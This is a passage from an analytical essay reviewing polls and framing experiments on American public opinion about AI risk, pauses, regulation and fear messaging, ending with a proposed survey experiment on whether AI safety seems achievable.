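| A ban on local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters supported a ban on more powerful AI, but only 21% did when the alternative was standards. If every voter answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully publish the higher number, and a lobbyist could truthfully publish the lower one. AIPI itself interprets the results as showing more opposition to leaving AI unregulated than demand for a ban, which seems right.

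The 82% who agreed that companies should wait for control are harder to reconcile with the 21% for the ban, which would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban starts at a lower level of ability than "smarter than humans", but the two proposals are otherwise similar. The main difference is that people could agree with the statement without giving up anything else.

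Forced choices can also be too easy when one option includes something hardly anyone wants, such as mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred a rapid advance at the risk of mistakes. The Fox News version was somewhat tougher because it gave a reason for speed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The race frame therefore lost badly even when the question stated it explicitly. But favouring a "careful" approach doesn't commit respondents to a particular rule, and people who think that the United States can be careful and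 still stay ahead had no way to say so.

### Does the public want a pause?

In the weeks after the pause letter of March 2023, the polling company YouGov described a pause on some AI development to respondents in three ways. In one version, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and another included a short statement of opposition. Across the three versions, support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%.

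Rethink Priorities suspected that mentioning so many leaders pressured people to agree. In its own survey of 2,444 adults, it wrote only that "some" had signed and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Net support was +26, compared with +39 in the YouGov version that included some opposition. Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the lower support, though it also recruited people from a different online panel.

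That difference is small compared with the 57 points over SB 1047, and support outweighed opposition in every version. I suspect many pollsters would say one reason is that the questions were similar. All of them introduced the pause as an idea from people who know about technology, and as far as the reported wordings show, none mentioned a drawback such as lost jobs or a Chinese lead. The results show that support for a pause withstands small changes in wording, but a question as hostile as the Chamber's would be a much harder test.

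Question format was a problem in later polls too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe, and that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at once. When people answer each question separately, they can support every proposal that sounds cautious.

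The same thing probably explains an apparent contradiction between two polls in September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new federal body sets rules and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with it. Two weeks later, only 30% chose stopping in a Quinnipiac University poll that offered several options, including slowing down. Many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer slowing down.

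### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters suddenly became interested in AI after an Anthropic researcher resigned and the company heads called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). They used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which is better than letting people volunteer online. Quinnipiac published its national poll of adults on 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

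| Pollster and subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC: the pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac: concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac: making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
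| Quinnipiac: what American AI companies should do | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, two other options or no answer 23% |
| Quinnipiac: the greater concern | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, neither 2%, no opinion 12% |

The AP-NORC question lets people say that AI is moving too fast but not why that concerns them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose chief concern about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone with that concern and a researcher who fears extinction could both answer "too fast". The 64% is therefore evidence of broad unease, not of support for any one remedy.

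Small changes in the answer choices may matter even for this simple question. In February, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The other 16% chose "not sure", which does not appear in the AP-NORC results. The share answering "too quickly" was almost identical in the two polls, but the combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 14 points higher in the later AP-NORC poll. Perhaps people with no firm opinion avoid the alarming answer when they can't choose "not sure". This is only a guess, because seven eventful months separated the polls.

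Other pollsters got different numbers. An Economist/YouGov survey in May put "too fast" at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on 16 September that half of voters said so. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted and published in March, asked a similar-sounding question about how the speed of AI development compared with people's expectations. In that poll, 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as expected and 8% more slowly, but people can be surprised by the speed of AI and still be very pleased with it.

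The 73% in Quinnipiac's headline comes from a question about how concerned respondents were that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% might well be somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities noticed the same problem in a 2023 YouGov question, in which 18% said they were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Respondents might have been reporting how likely they thought it was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. When Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood alone, only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Concern has probably grown since 2023, but the rise from 46% to 73% also reflects a change of pollster and wording.

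In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from its directly comparable March results. Pew's and AP-NORC's figures for "too fast" were also nearly the same in February and late September. The alarm in September may therefore have changed how much people heard about AI more than what they thought of it, although two comparisons are limited evidence. Agenda-setting researchers have distinguished between these effects since the 1960s.

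The support for independent safety standards is more convincing than most results of this kind because Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback and only 9% objected. But the drawback was slower AI development, which most Americans don't regard as one. Mentioning China or a delay to new medicines would have been a harder test.

### Support is not priority

People can support a proposal without caring much about it. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047 and only 14% wanted a veto. But 47% said that their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% more likely to vote against. This may be one reason why Newsom could veto a popular bill without much political risk. AIPI itself wrote that autumn that AI was a less prominent political issue than other topics.

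The gap was wider in 2023, when half the public supported a pause but 72% told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

Interest has grown since then, but most newer questions still measure the importance of one issue at a time. Fox News found in May 2026 that 40% of voters considered regulating AI extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Voters can call any number of issues urgent, and Fox cautions that "question wording and order can influence results". In June, 74% told AIPI that AI would become a more important political issue, an answer that reflects what they expect of other people as much as their own views.

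AP-NORC came a little closer to measuring priorities by asking about several goals for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could have rated all of these goals as important but did not, so the results give some indication of their priorities within AI policy. They don't show whether people would put AI ahead of rents or hospitals. McCombs and Shaw's method of letting voters name the main problems themselves would measure that better.

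Voters who care a great deal about AI will probably still vote on something else if they see no difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### What people were agreeing to wait for

Several of the most popular answers in these polls contain the word "until": companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it (82%), they should pause until somebody proves advanced AI safe (just under two-thirds), and they should stop until its safety can be evaluated (30%). People who expect a quick solution and people who expect none can give the same answer, as with the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence.

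AIPI's choice between standards and a ban rests on a larger assumption, that the standards would work. AIPI described them as including guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control, and 66% of voters chose them over a ban, as most people would if the guardrails worked. But Amodei and his critics disagree about whether anyone can build such guardrails for much more capable AI. Quinnipiac's poll has a similar gap. It found that 86% want companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, but it didn't ask what should happen if no company can meet them.

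None of these questions covers whether people think safety can be achieved in time. The Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 whether superhuman AI will be developed, and a majority believed it will. Pollsters could easily add a question on whether scientists will know how to control such AI before companies build it, with "not sure" among the answers, and then ask what companies should do if scientists don't know how. To offset people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, half the sample could read that scientists will know how and the other half that they won't.

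The follow-up would show how many of the 47% who want companies to slow down would want them to stop if the safety research fell behind. At present, a politician who claims to speak for those people is guessing. A large share of respondents would probably say they were not sure. Their answers would not be evidence about AI itself, since researchers disagree and most people have had little reason to study the matter.

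## Experiments on which messages about AI risk move people

Since 2020, researchers have run a number of experiments on which messages about AI risk change people's minds or persuade them to act. Campaigners want to know this, and polls record only how people answer a particular question. Most of the effects are small, and hardly any of the experiments measured what people did afterwards.

### Jobs, children and extinction

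*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, reports a survey of 1,063 Americans that tested which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, children came second and existential risk came last. Young adults were slightly more receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth of six.

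The survey has an advantage over most polls because respondents couldn't rate every message highly. But it only ranked the messages, so one had to come last even if all of them were persuasive. It had no control group and didn't measure opinions before and after people saw the messages. It shows that Americans found extinction less compelling than jobs, but not whether hearing about extinction persuades them, has no effect or puts them off.

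Three messages are also very few for judging a whole theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health. Without it, respondents chose mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They didn't test any of these explanations in their survey. The idea that people avoid reminders of death fits the results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. It is more plausible that people struggle to engage with dangers that seem unrelated to their own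 lives.

The paper's stated purpose is to mobilise the public, and it recommends using everyday concerns to build demand for measures against AI risks in general. That tactic may be sensible, but someone who signs a petition to protect jobs won't necessarily support a limit on superintelligence.

The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues expected bold warnings about extinction to catch people's attention and then be dismissed, so the huge audience for Coxon's posts doesn't contradict their prediction. By their reasoning, however, warnings about extinction should be more effective once people have a real incident to picture. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since.

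*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a British trial from March 2026 that had a similar result. The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. Reading about extinction made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a ranking, but the trial also took place before the attack.

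The consultancy Engagious held focus groups in July and August, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction to each message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but this suggests that campaigners can talk about catastrophe if they don't start with it.

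### Human terms and frightening content

Many critics of AI hype object to saying that AI "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views. They recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human or mechanical terms. For example, the human version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

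Describing AI in human terms made little difference. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, how AI would compare with human teachers. The articles were neutral, so the result may not apply to warnings that use human terms, such as Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could prevent harm from AI. Their confidence in testing is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring whether people think safety is achievable.

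Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. The data on society were about 147,000 times as likely if reading the articles had an effect as if it had none. For the data on testing, the ratio was about 37. These figures don't measure how far opinions moved.

The result about testing is weak because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions led to more doubtful answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The other four groups answered the same questions, so comparing the 97 readers with them could have ruled this out, but the reported analysis compares the readers only with their own earlier answers. The result about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times. The results on whether humans might lose control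 of AI were inconclusive.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, still advises campaigners to avoid describing AI in human terms. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also tells them to present problems as solvable through public action, and never to portray AI as unstoppable or its harms as inevitable.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, which the institute dates to between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message, mostly about bias in AI, for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4% to 6% when messages explained that people are involved at every stage of AI development. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5%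 when the message described AI as an echo of powerful people's interests, but by 1.8% when it described AI as an echo of society's biases.

These results show that people can absorb an explanation they have just read, but not that it makes them want stricter laws. The surveys asked about support for policies, but the graphs with the recommendations cover only people's understanding of AI. None of the tested messages presented AI as unstoppable, so the advice against doing so is reasonable but not a direct finding.

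### A single sentence and a whole article

In an older experiment, a single sentence about AI had little effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that it could "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

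| Sentence about AI | Average support for AI, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the progress and Pandora's box groups differed significantly, and the difference was 0.17 standard deviations, so their opinions overlapped almost entirely. Pictures had a clear effect only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with images of Ultron and a Terminator.

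Bingaman and colleagues suspected that longer texts would have larger effects. Another American experiment, in May 2024, used mock news articles of just over 400 words about AI's benefits or risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, while the one about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the one about benefits did not significantly reduce that support.

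Readers of the article about risks also agreed more strongly (by 0.31 points) that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Reading a page about risks was enough to move people towards putting the burden of proof on developers.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this check to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed slightly in patience as well as in what they read. The article also dealt with everyday harms rather than extinction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a longer warning about extinction would have.

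### Changing opinions without getting signatures

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments to study why AI had not divided voters as immigration or trade has. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. In the optimistic version the politician promised to promote the technology, in the pessimistic version to protect workers from it, and in the balanced version to do both. A control group read no statement.

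The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and why. They also offered participants three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

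The effects are percentage-point differences from the control group, in which 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, but this was true only of the optimistic and balanced statements.

The pessimistic statement was about jobs, the theme that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found most compelling. It persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Participants in Trippenbach's focus groups cared about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which may explain this result. Alternatively, people who have just read a politician's promise to deal with a problem may see less need for a petition.

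About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only how each statement affected people's stated willingness to sign.

The statements tended to weaken people's existing views, as the optimistic one mainly moved pessimists and the pessimistic one mainly moved optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why political parties had avoided the subject, since a party gains little from an issue that pushes voters towards the middle. By September 2026 politicians were no longer avoiding it, so voters may now react differently.

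### Why the effects may not last

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. Each group had only about 750 people left, so the follow-up could easily have missed an effect half the size of the original. Still, it gives no reason to think that a single message has a lasting effect.

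A message's effect should fade if it mainly brings certain considerations to mind. Someone who has just read about layoffs will think of layoffs when asked about AI, but two months later may think of a helpful chatbot or a news story instead. The effect might last longer if the message teaches people something new. Repetition could also build up an effect that a single reading doesn't have, but nearly all these experiments, like those of Hoes and Gilardi, measured opinions immediately after one sitting.

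People outside experiments also hear opposing messages. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to cancel out, leaving people close to their original opinions. In Bingaman's study, the participants who read both sentences also ended up close to the control group, although the effects were too small for a good test.

PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a test with about 570 people. When participants saw only arguments for existential risk, their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average. When they also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate than raised it. A campaigner who tests a warning alone may therefore overestimate how persuasive it will be in a real debate.

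A longer discussion can raise concern about AI risk even when it includes objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares gave a short talk and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

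Soares could answer each objection, which may be why the counterarguments had less effect there than in the AI Impacts survey. But the event had no control group, Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard.

### Fear and a workable remedy

The Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992, describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message, as *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) explains. If it seems serious, they judge whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who feel capable try to reduce the danger, while those who feel helpless try to reduce their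 fear by denying the message or avoiding the subject.

Fear-based messages seem to work better when they tell people how to respond, but it is less certain that people turn away from messages without that information. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) cites a 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen, which found that strong fear appeals with clear solutions were the most persuasive and that frightening people without offering a way to cope could backfire. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that fear-based messages generally worked, and worked better with information about how to respond.

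Much of this research is about health, where people can often act alone, such as by giving up smoking. No individual can make superintelligence safe, so climate change is a closer comparison. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the dire ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it. The study was small and included only students, so it deserves limited weight.

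In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment, which tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages that aroused negative emotions were the most effective at making people willing to share information about climate change, increasing willingness by about 12%. But no approach got people to do more of a tedious task that led to trees being planted, and several made them do less. Coxon's posts may have worked in a similar way, since passing on an alarming message takes far less effort than campaigning for a law.

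*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) used Witte's model only to develop a questionnaire about the perceived threats of AI. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the distinction between threat and efficacy. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or fuller information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. The fuller information lowered trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on chatbots, and confidence fell among those who dislike analytical thinking.

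In a study of 1,200 Americans about existential risk from AI, a fearful message raised perceived risk the most. A hopeful message increased support for AI regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. This fits Witte's view that efficacy matters. But the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, and it made people more likely to look for information about AI risk rather than avoid it.

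### An experiment on whether safety is achievable

None of these studies gave people different messages about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe in time, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. FrameWorks tested criticism of the present situation with and without a vision of a better future, but those messages were about bias. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) considers people's belief in what scientists can achieve together, but its aim is to explain what makes people support beneficial AI.

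An experiment on whether safety seems achievable would have to separate two remedies: researchers might learn to control superintelligence, or governments might prevent companies from building it. Someone who hears that researchers can't make superintelligence safe still has a remedy if a ban could work. Witte's model therefore predicts avoidance mainly among people who hear that nobody can make superintelligence safe or stop companies from building it. It doesn't predict that campaigners for a ban will lose their audience by being pessimistic about alignment.

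Six groups could read the same short warning about AI agents escaping human control. In the next paragraph, each group would read that leading researchers expect to solve the problem in time, that they expect to fail, or that they disagree. In a final sentence, each would read either that governments could enforce a halt or that they could not, with one group for each combination. A seventh group would read about something unrelated. Real quotations exist for all three accounts of what researchers expect, so experimenters would not need to invent experts, but they should tell participants afterwards about the full range of opinion.

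Afterwards, participants would choose between continuing, slowing and stopping AI development. They could also choose to read either another article about AI risk or one about gardening, which would measure avoidance better than asking about it. A button that sends a message to their representative would measure action. An open question about the country's main problems would show whether the warning had affected their priorities as well as their opinions.

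Hearing that safety is achievable might make people more willing to support a slowdown, as Witte's model suggests, or it might reassure them so much that they see no need for one.

Each group would need about 1,600 people to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups. The total would be roughly 11,000, about as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. The researchers should interview people again after a week and after two months, and give half of each group an opposing article in between. They would need to recruit extra people at the start to allow for dropouts.
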